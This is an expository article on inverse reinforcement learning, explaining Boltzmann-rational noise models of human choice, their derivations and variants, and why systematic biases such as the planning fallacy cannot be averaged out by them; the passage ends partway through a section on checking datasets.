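# Noise models of human irrationality in inverse reinforcement learning, and why systematic biases defeat them

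## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what it must assume

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. An IRL algorithm takes a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver chose, and returns a reward function, which is a numerical description of how much the driver cares about things such as time, distance and hills. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in 2000. By then, econometricians had spent more than a decade on a closely related problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields ended up with very similar mathematics.

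In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that earns the most reward. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. It works much less well for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, because nobody knows what formula to write down. IRL is called inverse because it infers the reward function from behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

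Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the problems caused by a wrong model of the person in IRL, stress that nobody observes a human reward function directly. Every IRL method has to infer it from behaviour, which requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from random noise.

### A decision problem and its parts

IRL describes the situation a person acts in as a Markov decision process. For example, a commuter might leave home each morning and either walk through the park or go to the bus stop. The *states* are the places the commuter can be: home, park, bus stop, and office. The *actions* are what the commuter can do in each state: set off through the park or go to the stop from home, keep walking in the park, or wait at the stop. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state after each action. In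 this example, the park route always takes two steps, and each step of waiting has a one-half chance of bringing a bus, which goes straight to the office. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the commuter got there.

The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens. This commuter gets 10 for reaching the office, −2 for each step of walking and −1 for each step of waiting. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount rate*, here 0.9.

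The *return* of a particular journey is the sum of its discounted rewards. Walking earns −2 at the first step, then −2 + 10 at the second, so its return is −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2. The bus journey has no fixed return because the wait is random, and this is where the *Q-value* comes in: the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state, supposing that the person chooses as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

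Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′),

where R(s, a) is the reward to expect at once, γ is the discount rate, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. For waiting at the stop, the equation reads Q = −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × Q, which gives about 7.3. Going to the stop from home is one step earlier and costs nothing, so its Q-value is 0.9 times that, or about 6.5. The bus beats the park.

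A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The best policy here is to take the bus every morning, but a real commuter might take it nine mornings in ten.

### Reward, planner and the inference backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a function that connects the reward function to the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this function the *planner* and write π = p(R), where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their mistakes, false beliefs and shortcuts. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, add a second input, the states, actions and transitions of the environment, because a person with the same wants will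 act differently in a different environment.

Other papers call the planner a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2023) say in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most IRL algorithms use one of three such models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. Under Boltzmann rationality, an action becomes exponentially more likely as its Q-value rises. Maximum causal entropy is closely related, and assumes that the person trades off reward against keeping their choices random.

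IRL inverts the planner: given the policy, or a sample of actions from it, find the R that went in. There is rarely a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which the observed behaviour makes sense if the agent values any one of three different states. Their response, in 2007, was to stop looking for one reward function and compute a probability for each candidate. By Bayes' theorem,

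P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R).

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a reward function R after seeing the behaviour, and P(R) is the prior, its probability before seeing the behaviour. Each remaining factor is the probability of one observed action in the state where the person took it, computed by running the planner on R and reading the probability from the resulting policy. The factors can be multiplied because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the policy stays the same over time, so once R is given, earlier actions carry no further information about later ones.

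The full likelihood also includes the transition probabilities, since the data record where each action led. But the chance of a bus arriving does not depend on what the commuter wants. As *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, when the transitions are known, their contribution is the same constant for every R and cancels. The planner therefore affects the calculation only through the likelihood of the actions.

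One place is enough to change the result, as the commuter example shows. Suppose an observer initially considers two reward functions equally probable. In the one above, each step of walking gives −2. In the other, the commuter enjoys the park and each step gives +1, so walking has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9 and beats the bus. The observer then sees the commuter walk three mornings in a row.

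If the planner picks the better action with probability 0.9, a commuter who dislikes walking would produce those three mornings with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and one who enjoys it would produce them with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The posterior probability that the commuter enjoys the park is then 99.9 per cent.

Suppose instead that the commuter wrongly believes each step of waiting has only a one-in-ten chance of bringing a bus. Solving the Bellman equation again with that belief gives the bus a value of exactly 0, so walking looks better under both reward functions. Both give the three mornings a probability of 0.729, so the posterior stays at 50–50, whereas the earlier assumption left the observer nearly certain from the same mornings and prior.

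An observer who is unsure of the planner can average over several, but must then assume a weight for each. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that without these weights the likelihood has no definite value. They also prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward.

### Copying behaviour and learning what someone wants

How much a wrong planner matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate separate two purposes. An engineer may want a machine to imitate an expert. If the machine drives like the expert, it makes little difference whether its reward function matches the expert's motives. Someone else may want to learn a person's preferences, and then the reward function itself must be correct. Ramachandran and Amir had earlier made a similar distinction between apprenticeship learning and reward learning.

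Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that assigns each observed action the logarithm of its probability. For a commuter who takes the bus nine mornings in ten, the reward is about −0.1 for going to the stop, −2.3 for setting off through the park, and 0 wherever only one action is available. The bus has the higher reward, so the planner from the example above returns exactly the observed policy, even though the reward function contains nothing about waiting, walking or getting to work.

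As long as the timetable stays the same, this does no harm to a machine that copies the commuter. Suppose the bus company then cuts the service, so that each step of waiting really does have only a one-in-ten chance of ending the wait. A commuter who wants the same things as before and knows about the cut should now walk, but the logarithmic reward still favours the bus, and would even if the buses stopped running.

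Economists care about this because they often want to predict behaviour under conditions that have never existed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that a model that only reproduced past purchases could not support predictions about other rates. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate different rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

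The distinction matters even more when a machine is supposed to do better than the person it learns from. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, argues that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour only lets a machine reproduce that behaviour. To improve on it, the machine must keep the person's pursuit of a goal and drop their errors, and it relies on the planner to tell the two apart. Christiano grants that simple error models have worked well enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will carry over to designing a city or running a company.

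Measuring how accurately a model predicts actions is also a poor way to detect a wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person just likes boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but a small mistake about how the work leads to it could easily score lower.

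### Random error and systematic bias

The different ways people depart from their best action have very different effects on the inference. *Limited or Biased* (2022), on modelling human investors, divides these departures into random errors and systematic deviations from the optimum.

A typist who means to hit E but hits R has made a random error. The next slip will probably land on a different key, and over a thousand attempts E will still be by far the most common result, so an observer with enough keystrokes can work out what the typist meant. Errors of judgement can also be random. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* cites an example from the literature on noise, in which doctors reviewing the same case a second time often disagree with their own first diagnosis.

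Habitually underestimating how long work takes differs from random error because the mistakes tend to go in the same direction. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all near the end of an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. The average best estimate was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own estimate. When asked for a date assuming everything went as badly as it could, the students gave an average of 48.6 days, and just under half finished within their own worst-case estimate.

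Surveying a thousand such students would measure the three-week gap more precisely but would not shrink it. The gap is a *systematic bias*, a deviation that recurs in the same direction in similar situations, so more data does not average it out. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) makes the same distinction in terms of time, describing systematic deviations as consistent from one occasion to the next, whereas random ones would be independent. The students' estimates still correlated at 0.77 with the actual times, so anyone who knew about the bias could have made good forecasts by adding three weeks.

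The words "similar situations" matter in that definition because a bias can be regular within one kind of task and absent or reversed in another. *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021) compared nine surgeons' time estimates with the actual times for 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3 per cent but showed no significant underestimate of the time they spent operating. *Self-regulation of time* reports disagreement in the wider research on time estimation over whether people generally guess too low or too high. An observer therefore cannot correct for such a bias by applying one adjustment to everything a person does.

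When someone plans from a wrong estimate, their actions will be wrong too. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would guess that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. An observer who assumes that people make only random errors has no reason to prefer that guess to the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

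## How the noise model works

The commuter in the earlier example picked the worse route one morning in ten, however much worse it was. Boltzmann rationality, the standard noise model, makes an error rarer the more it costs. Its formula is the softmax function,

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The exponential turns every Q-value into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1.

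The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the highest-value action approaches 1. The commuter's Q-values were about 6.5 for the bus and 5.2 for walking, so the formula predicts taking the bus on 53 per cent of mornings at β = 0.1, 79 per cent at β = 1 and 99.9 per cent at β = 5.

Choice probabilities in the model depend only on the differences between Q-values. Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, show that the odds of one option over another are exp(β × the difference in value), so adding 100 to every Q-value changes nothing. Doubling every Q-value has the same effect as doubling β. Behaviour therefore cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with mild preferences who chooses carefully. Many researchers fix β at 1 and let the scale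 of the reward function determine how consistently the modelled person chooses.

When the scale of the reward is fixed, β determines how much an observer learns from each action. The observer in the earlier example starts out undecided about whether the commuter enjoys the park, then sees three walks in a row. At β = 1, the posterior probability that the commuter enjoys the park is 99 per cent. At β = 0.1 it is only 69 per cent, because a careless commuter could easily have walked three times without enjoying the park.

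With two options the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q(A) − Q(B)))),

an S-shaped curve that passes through one half when the options are equally good. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. AI developers use it when they ask people which of two chatbot answers is better. They give each answer a score and adjust the scores until the formula matches the judgements.

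### Where the formula comes from

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the softmax from an assumption about probabilities alone. Luce's choice axiom holds that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Under this axiom, a diner who picks fish twice as often as pasta will still do so after the restaurant adds soup. The axiom fails if the new dish is nearly a copy of an old one.

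If pasta has a strength of 1 and every other dish has a strength equal to its odds of being chosen over pasta, the axiom guarantees that the same strengths work for every menu. The probability of choosing a dish is then its strength divided by the total strength of all the dishes on the menu. A Decision Science News article on Luce's career calls this the ratio rule.

The ratio rule alone allows formulas other than the exponential. The exponential follows if we also assume that the odds depend only on the difference in value. Suppose a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, and fish beats pasta by 1 while pasta beats soup by 1. Fish then beats soup by 2, and the odds must be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. A gap of 3 must give odds of 27 to 1. Each increase of 1 in the gap multiplies the odds by 3, so the odds grow exponentially with the gap.

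Economists usually start from random utility instead. Each time a person chooses, every option's Q-value receives a fresh random shock, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof. At β = 1, the chance that an option with value Q totals less than x is exp(−e^Q × e^−x). For option k to win with a total of x, all its rivals must total less than x. Multiplying the density of k at x by the rivals' chances gives

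e^Q(k) × e^−x × exp(−S × e^−x),

where S is the sum of e^Q over all the options. Integrating over every possible x leaves e^Q(k) / S. Other values of β correspond to larger or smaller shocks: the bigger the shocks, the lower β.

A third derivation treats precision as something a person has to pay for. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) describe a decision maker who balances the value of the options against the cost of making choices less random. They measure randomness by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) × log p(a), which is 0 for a certain choice and log n for an even split among n options. The person picks the probabilities p that maximise

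Σ p(a) × Q(a) + (1/β) × H(p).

At the best p, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(a) − (1/β) × (log p(a) + 1) is the same for every action. Then log p(a) equals β × Q(a) plus a constant, which gives the softmax again. Penalizing information is equivalent to rewarding entropy here, because the penalized information is log n minus the entropy.

These derivations explain a commuter's decision to walk one morning in very different ways. The commuter may have arranged to meet a friend in the park, in which case walking was not a mistake but a response to a shock that the observer cannot see. Or the commuter may not have bothered to think. Kang proves that the economists' model with Gumbel shocks and the machine-learning model with an entropy bonus produce the same distribution of behaviour, even over many steps, so an observer who records only states and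 actions cannot tell which model produced them.

### Why the model is convenient

If a model assumes that people always choose optimally, a single mistake rules out the true reward function. Suppose a commuter who dislikes walking takes the bus on 99 mornings and walks on one. That record has zero probability under the true reward function if choices are assumed to be perfect, but under Boltzmann rationality at β = 1, the one walk only multiplies the likelihood by 0.21. Gleave and Toyer (2022) stress in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any set of demonstrations has positive probability under such a model, even if no interesting reward function would make all of them optimal. Human demonstrations usually include some that such a reward function would not make optimal.

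The likelihood also has a usable gradient, so an algorithm can work out which small change to the reward function would make the observed behaviour more probable. With a perfect planner, small changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour until one changes which action is best, and the choice then switches abruptly. With the softmax, the log-probability of a chosen action rises at a rate of β × (1 − P) per unit increase in its Q-value, where P is the action's probability under the model. Observing a walk that had a probability of 21 per cent therefore pushes up the estimated value of walking almost four times as strongly as observing a bus ride that had a probability of 79 per cent pushes up the value of the bus.

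If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes walked and minutes waited, Gleave and Toyer show that the maximum causal entropy gradient over many steps is the demonstrator's average total of each feature minus the total that the planner produces with the current weights. If the commuter's walking total is higher than the planner's, the algorithm raises the weight on walking and runs the planner again. It repeats this process until the totals agree.

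Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that once the learned policy's feature totals match the demonstrator's, the policy earns as much reward as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights on those features. This holds even if the algorithm infers the wrong weights, so matching totals helps with copying behaviour but not with learning what someone wants.

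### Where the noise sits

The softmax takes Q-values as input, and in a problem with several steps, an action's Q-value depends on what the person will do afterwards. A planner can treat those later choices as perfect, or as noisy like the current one. The literature contains at least four versions, and they rank a person's options differently.

A small example shows how they differ. A traveller can take a sure reward of 1.9 or go to a junction and choose between rewards of 2 and 0. There is no discounting, and β = 1. At the junction, the softmax gives the traveller an 88 per cent chance of picking the 2. The difference is in how much the junction is worth to the traveller before setting off.

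The simplest version adds noise only when the agent acts. Every Q-value is calculated as if all later choices will be perfect, as in the Bellman equation given earlier, and the softmax then turns those values into probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method works this way, as does Skalse and Abate's definition of Boltzmann rationality. In this version the junction is worth 2, so the traveller slightly prefers it to the sure 1.9. Oddly, the traveller chooses wrongly at junctions like this one 12 per cent of the time but never expects to.

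The model can instead include noise in the planning, so that people foresee their own errors. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) does this by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average of the options' values, weighted by their softmax probabilities. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) writes the same idea as a recursion, in which an action's expected utility depends on the softmax choices the person expects to make later. It also varies that expectation to model people who do not foresee giving in to temptation. In the example, the junction is worth 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0, or about 1.76, so the traveller now prefers the sure 1.9. Similarly, a driver who often misses a complicated exit might choose a slower but simpler road.

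Maximum causal entropy replaces the maximum with a *log-sum-exp*:

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a)),

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the action probabilities are the softmax of these new Q-values. The junction is worth log(e² + e⁰), or about 2.13, which is more than the better option, which is worth 2. The junction's value is the sum of the traveller's expected reward, 1.76, and an entropy bonus of 0.37 for the randomness of an 88–12 choice.

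A value above 2 makes sense if the noise consists of real, passing tastes. Someone who will know at the junction what they feel like that day can choose accordingly, and the better of two fluctuating options is on average better than either one alone. If the noise consists of slips, the person gains nothing from it, and 1.76 is the right figure. The data cannot distinguish a private taste from an entropy bonus, but which value is right depends on whether either of them is a fair description of the person.

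The bonus also grows with the number of options. Under maximum causal entropy with β = 1, a junction with ten worthless exits is worth log 10, or about 2.3, so the traveller would prefer it to a certain reward of 2. The junction is worth nothing if noise enters only when the traveller acts, or if the traveller plans for its own errors. As β rises, the three ways of planning converge, because the bonus for n options is at most (1/β) × log n and errors become less likely.

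The version of the noise model an observer uses changes what they infer. Suppose the sure option's value is unknown, and travellers split evenly between it and the junction. An observer who puts the noise at the moment of acting will infer a value of 2. One who assumes that travellers foresee their errors will infer 1.76, and one who uses maximum causal entropy will infer 2.13.

### Noise over whole trajectories

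Ziebart and colleagues' original method, maximum entropy IRL, applies the softmax to entire trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(β × its return), so trajectories with the same return are equally likely. They derived this by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature totals.

When each action has only one possible outcome, this gives the same behaviour as maximum causal entropy. In the traveller's case, the three possible trajectories have weights e² = 7.4, e⁰ = 1 and e^1.9 = 6.7. The two that pass through the junction have 56 per cent of the total weight, the same share that the log-sum-exp equations give.

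Applying the softmax to whole trajectories gives different predictions from applying it to each action. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, where the first fork separates route 3 from the other two and a later fork separates routes 1 and 2. Softmax choices at each fork give route 3 half of the traffic and the others a quarter each. The split changes on the way back from B to A, because the forks come in a different order. Applied to whole trajectories, the softmax gives each route a third in both directions. In their comparison on Pittsburgh taxi trips, the most likely route under the trajectory model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, slightly more than the 77.3 per cent for the model with noise at each action.

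Random outcomes cause a more serious problem, because the person chooses only the actions and chance decides the rest of the trajectory. The obvious extension multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events. Ziebart and colleagues offered this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour, and they treated the Pittsburgh road network as deterministic.

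The approximation can be badly wrong in other cases. Suppose the alternative to the sure 1.9 is a fair coin toss that pays 4 for heads and −100 for tails. The toss has an expected value of −48, and the traveller would almost never take it under any of the other three versions. When the model is applied to trajectories with β = 1, heads has a weight of 0.5 × e⁴, or about 27, tails has a weight of almost zero, and the sure option has a weight of 6.7. The model therefore gives an 80 per cent probability to tossing the coin and getting heads, although that probability cannot exceed 50 per cent with a fair coin.

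Gleave and Toyer illustrate the fault with a similar example, a risky shortcut. The penalty for an unlikely outcome is only the negative logarithm of its probability, about 0.69 for the coin toss, so a large enough prize easily outweighs it. The size of the loss hardly affects the calculation. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same fault as an agent assuming that it can partly influence chance. In IRL, an observer using this model who sees someone sensibly refuse the coin toss will take the refusal as evidence that the person values a prize of 4 less than they do.

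Maximum causal entropy removes the problem by averaging over chance outcomes before applying the exponential, so the coin toss keeps its value of −48. "Causal" means that each choice can depend only on what the person knows when making it. The entropy term counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that this leaves out the "bonus entropy" of the environment, which would otherwise make places attractive just for being unpredictable.

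It is not always clear which version a paper uses. Chan and colleagues use the name Boltzmann rationality for noise inside planning, while Laidlaw and Dragan use it for noise over trajectories. Laidlaw and Dragan also note that once the reward function is known, a person's past actions do not change the model's predictions in a given state, which is why they put the noise over whole policies instead. The same is true of all four versions here, so they predict that someone who has taken the same wrong turning every day for a month is no more likely to take it tomorrow than if they had never taken it.

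### Rare, large errors

Using a single β for every action assumes that a person is equally reliable throughout. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) considers data in which most actions are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. Its example is taxi records, where most drivers know the roads and are honest, but some are new and some take detours to raise the fare.

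The ordinary softmax handles such records poorly. At β = 1, an action whose Q-value is 10 below the best has a probability of at most 1 in 22,000. A few fraudulent detours can therefore greatly distort the estimated reward function, making detours look sensible. Lowering β for everyone would reduce this effect, but we would also learn less from the honest drivers.

Zheng and colleagues instead give each action its own reliability, a number between 0 and 1, in place of β. They write it as exp(−u²) and give u a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at 0 and long tails. Most actions then have a reliability near 1, but an action that fits the rest of the data very badly can drop to near 0 without much penalty. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating each action's reliability, so the detours gradually lose their influence on the reward estimate. This works only while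 the detours are rare, because the algorithm identifies a bad action by how poorly it fits a reward function learned mostly from good ones.

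## Data the noise model fits, and why it fits

The Pittsburgh taxi trips show how well the noise model can predict real behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of these as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, which may have removed some of the trips that are hardest to explain as near-optimal planning. They then fitted a reward function to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested how well the model predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

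A rule that picks the fastest route, with nothing learned about the drivers, matched 72.4 per cent of the distance, compared with 78.8 per cent for the model with noise over whole trajectories. Much of the model's success therefore comes from taxi drivers staying close to the fastest route. On a stricter measure, the share of trips on which at least 90 per cent of the distance matched, the fastest-route rule scored 43 per cent and the trajectory model 53 per cent.

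Both measures use only the single most likely route, so they test the reward function more than the noise. Ziebart and colleagues also report the average log-probability that each noise model gave to the drivers' actual routes. It was −6.85 for noise over trajectories and −7.91 for noise at each action, so a typical route was nearly three times as probable under the trajectory model. This is good evidence for one kind of noise over the other, but not for noise over consistent error, because no model in the comparison allowed for consistent error. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, trained a related model on the same 25 drivers, so its results are not an independent test.

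Economists have tried the softmax on people playing games in laboratories. In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume that players choose by the softmax of their expected payoffs, and that they calculate those payoffs from how the others actually play, errors included. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities in which every player responds to the others this way. As β rises, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice.

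In the traveller's dilemma, an airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner claims between $2 and $100. The airline pays both owners the lower claim, then gives a $2 bonus to whoever claimed less and takes $2 from the other. If both plan to claim $100, either can gain a dollar by claiming $99 instead. The other can then do better with $98, and this undercutting continues until both claim $2, which is the only Nash equilibrium. But a traveller who expects the other to claim somewhere in the nineties would lose nearly everything by claiming $2, and very little by claiming a few dollars too much.

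Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that for some payoffs the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the range while the quantal response equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the top. They also report that payoff changes that don't alter the Nash prediction often greatly change what people do in experiments, and that the noise model can account for this.

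*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) instead tested whether people themselves use a noise model to infer someone else's goal. In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots, introduced as aliens, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animation stopped partway and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings for 99 such clips with the posterior from Bayesian inference using a softmax planner.

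The planner's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82 when noise was its only explanation for departures from the shortest path. Letting the alien occasionally change goals raised the correlation to 0.97. A crude rule based only on the last move reached 0.96, so most of these clips did not require much inference. In the second experiment, viewers saw the alien's whole path and judged what its goal had been earlier. There the noise-only planner's correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.95 when goals could change.

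In the third experiment, 23 people saw up to four trips by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. In some conditions the alien kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square, and people concluded that it meant to go there and expected it to do so again. Their predictions correlated at 0.96 with those of a planner with intermediate goals, and at −0.03 with those of the noise-only planner.

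These correlations are high, but they concern the viewers' judgments. Baker and colleagues designed the aliens' paths, so the experiments contain no data on how people choose when pursuing their own goals.

### How much a good fit proves

A Nash equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium without noise, so adding noise can never make the best fit worse. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that the general model can fit any behaviour that gives every action some probability, in any game with finitely many players and actions. For any such behaviour, there are random shocks that make it a quantal response equilibrium. This holds even if the shocks must average zero and be independent of one another, or if they may be correlated but must all have the same distribution.

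Goeree and colleagues give a version of the construction for one person and two options, worth 1 and 2. The better option never receives a shock. The worse one receives a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so its average shock is zero. When the shock is +2, the worse option totals 3, which is more than 2, so the person picks it. Someone who picks the worse option 90 per cent of the time therefore counts as a maximiser with unbiased noise.

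The standard softmax, with its independent Gumbel shocks, is much more restricted. Its only free parameter is β, and in a game with three or more actions, varying β usually cannot produce every pattern of choices. How much the model rules out depends on the game. Haile and colleagues re-examine a three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's study in which one action becomes unattractive if there is any chance that the opponent will err. Once β is high enough for players to avoid that action, the softmax can produce almost any split between the other two, provided the better one is chosen at least as often. A close fit in this game would show little more than that players avoid a bad action and prefer the better of the remaining two. Haile and colleagues recommend computing the range of behaviour the model could have produced before treating a good fit as support for it.

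Experimenters know the payoffs because they set them, but IRL has to infer them. If the shocks can have any distribution that averages zero, the same theorem implies that the choices in a single game reveal nothing about the payoffs. Haile and colleagues note that this also holds for one person choosing alone. Assuming softmax noise does not help much by itself, because in any one situation the logarithmic reward described earlier, divided by β, fits the choices perfectly.

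An IRL model is limited in practice because the same reward function has to work in many situations. The taxi study is fairly strong in this respect. Ziebart and colleagues described more than 300,000 road segments using only 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, so the model was too small to memorise the routes. They tested its predictions on trips they had not used for fitting. However, these trips came from the same drivers in the same city, so a habit that distorted the fitted reward function could improve the predictions just as much as a real preference would.

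Neither group of economists concludes that the noise model has no testable content. Goeree and colleagues reply to the theorem by restricting how choice probabilities can depend on payoffs. Every action must have some probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with the payoffs. An action must become more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, and people must choose better actions more often than worse ones. The softmax and many other formulas meet all four requirements, but the choices of the person in the two-option example do not.

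Haile and colleagues prefer tests that change the game and assume that the noise stays the same. Under this assumption, they rank the actions by how much their expected payoffs rose from the first game to the second. They prove that people should choose the top action at least as often as before, the top two together at least as often as before, and so on down the list. If people do not, no fixed distribution of shocks can explain both games.

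### When the model should fit

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, say the assumption of near-optimal choice is false in fundamental ways. They think it remains in use because it leads to algorithms that work on large problems and predictions that carry over to new ones. The derivations of the softmax suggest where the assumption should also be roughly true.

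For the noise model to fit, people must choose the best action, or one close to it, most of the time. The softmax makes the highest-value action the most common one under whatever reward function the algorithm returns, so the model is a better fit for a taxi driver who knows the city than for a tourist who does not.

The noise model predicts that people make worse errors less often. Goeree and colleagues trace this idea to perception experiments in which people say which of two lights is brighter. People seldom get it wrong when the difference is large, but they are close to guessing when it is tiny. The same pattern probably holds when they judge which of two similar routes is quicker. It doesn't hold when they press the wrong button on a ticket machine, since a slip is as likely to hit an expensive ticket as a cheap one.

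Errors also have to be independent from one choice to the next. A false belief violates this condition because it persists from day to day. Learning violates it too. According to Haile and colleagues, several studies of games found that the best-fitting noise changed as players gained experience.

The options must also be distinct. The commuter from the earlier example takes the bus on 79 per cent of mornings at β = 1. If the bus company adds an identical stop beside the first, the softmax treats it as another option and predicts that the commuter will take the bus on 88 per cent of mornings, although nothing that matters to the commuter has changed.

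The softmax can also fit well when no one is noisy. Suppose 1,000 commuters have the same reward function, but each misjudges the wait for the bus by a fixed personal amount, some too pessimistically and others too optimistically. Each takes the same route every day. If their errors centre on zero and follow a logistic distribution, as the difference between two Gumbel shocks does, 79 per cent of them take the bus, as the softmax predicts at β = 1. When the timetable improves or gets worse, the share moves along the same S-shaped curve as the softmax.

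Telling these commuters apart from 1,000 noisy ones requires individual records, not just daily totals. If errors were independent, fewer than 1 in 100 commuters would walk three mornings in a row, compared with 21 in 100 if misjudgements were fixed. Differences in taste have the same effect on totals, and Goeree and colleagues list risk aversion, envy and altruism among what an economist's random shocks may represent. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one reward function to all 25 taxi drivers, so we cannot tell from their results whether each driver's departures from the best route were random or habitual.

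Pooling can make biases look like random noise only if they differ between people and roughly cancel. If most commuters overestimate the wait, the whole curve shifts. The softmax will still fit it well, but with the wrong value for the bus.

### Three checks on a dataset

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite Orsini and colleagues (2021) as evidence that data from human subjects differs detectably from data synthesised with the standard planners. A detectable difference may be harmless, so it helps to know which condition has failed. Anyone with a reasonably detailed dataset can check three of the model's predictions.

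One test of a noise model is whether, in each situation, people choose higher-valued options more often than lower-valued ones. The values have to come from somewhere other than the choices being tested, such as the payoffs in an experiment or a reward function fitted to other situations. Otherwise the algorithm will have picked values that produce the right order. A failure does not always mean that people are biased, because choices of the best option can be divided among near-copies of it, so that a worse option is chosen most often. A pass is weak evidence for any particular noise model, since many kinds of noise would produce the same order.

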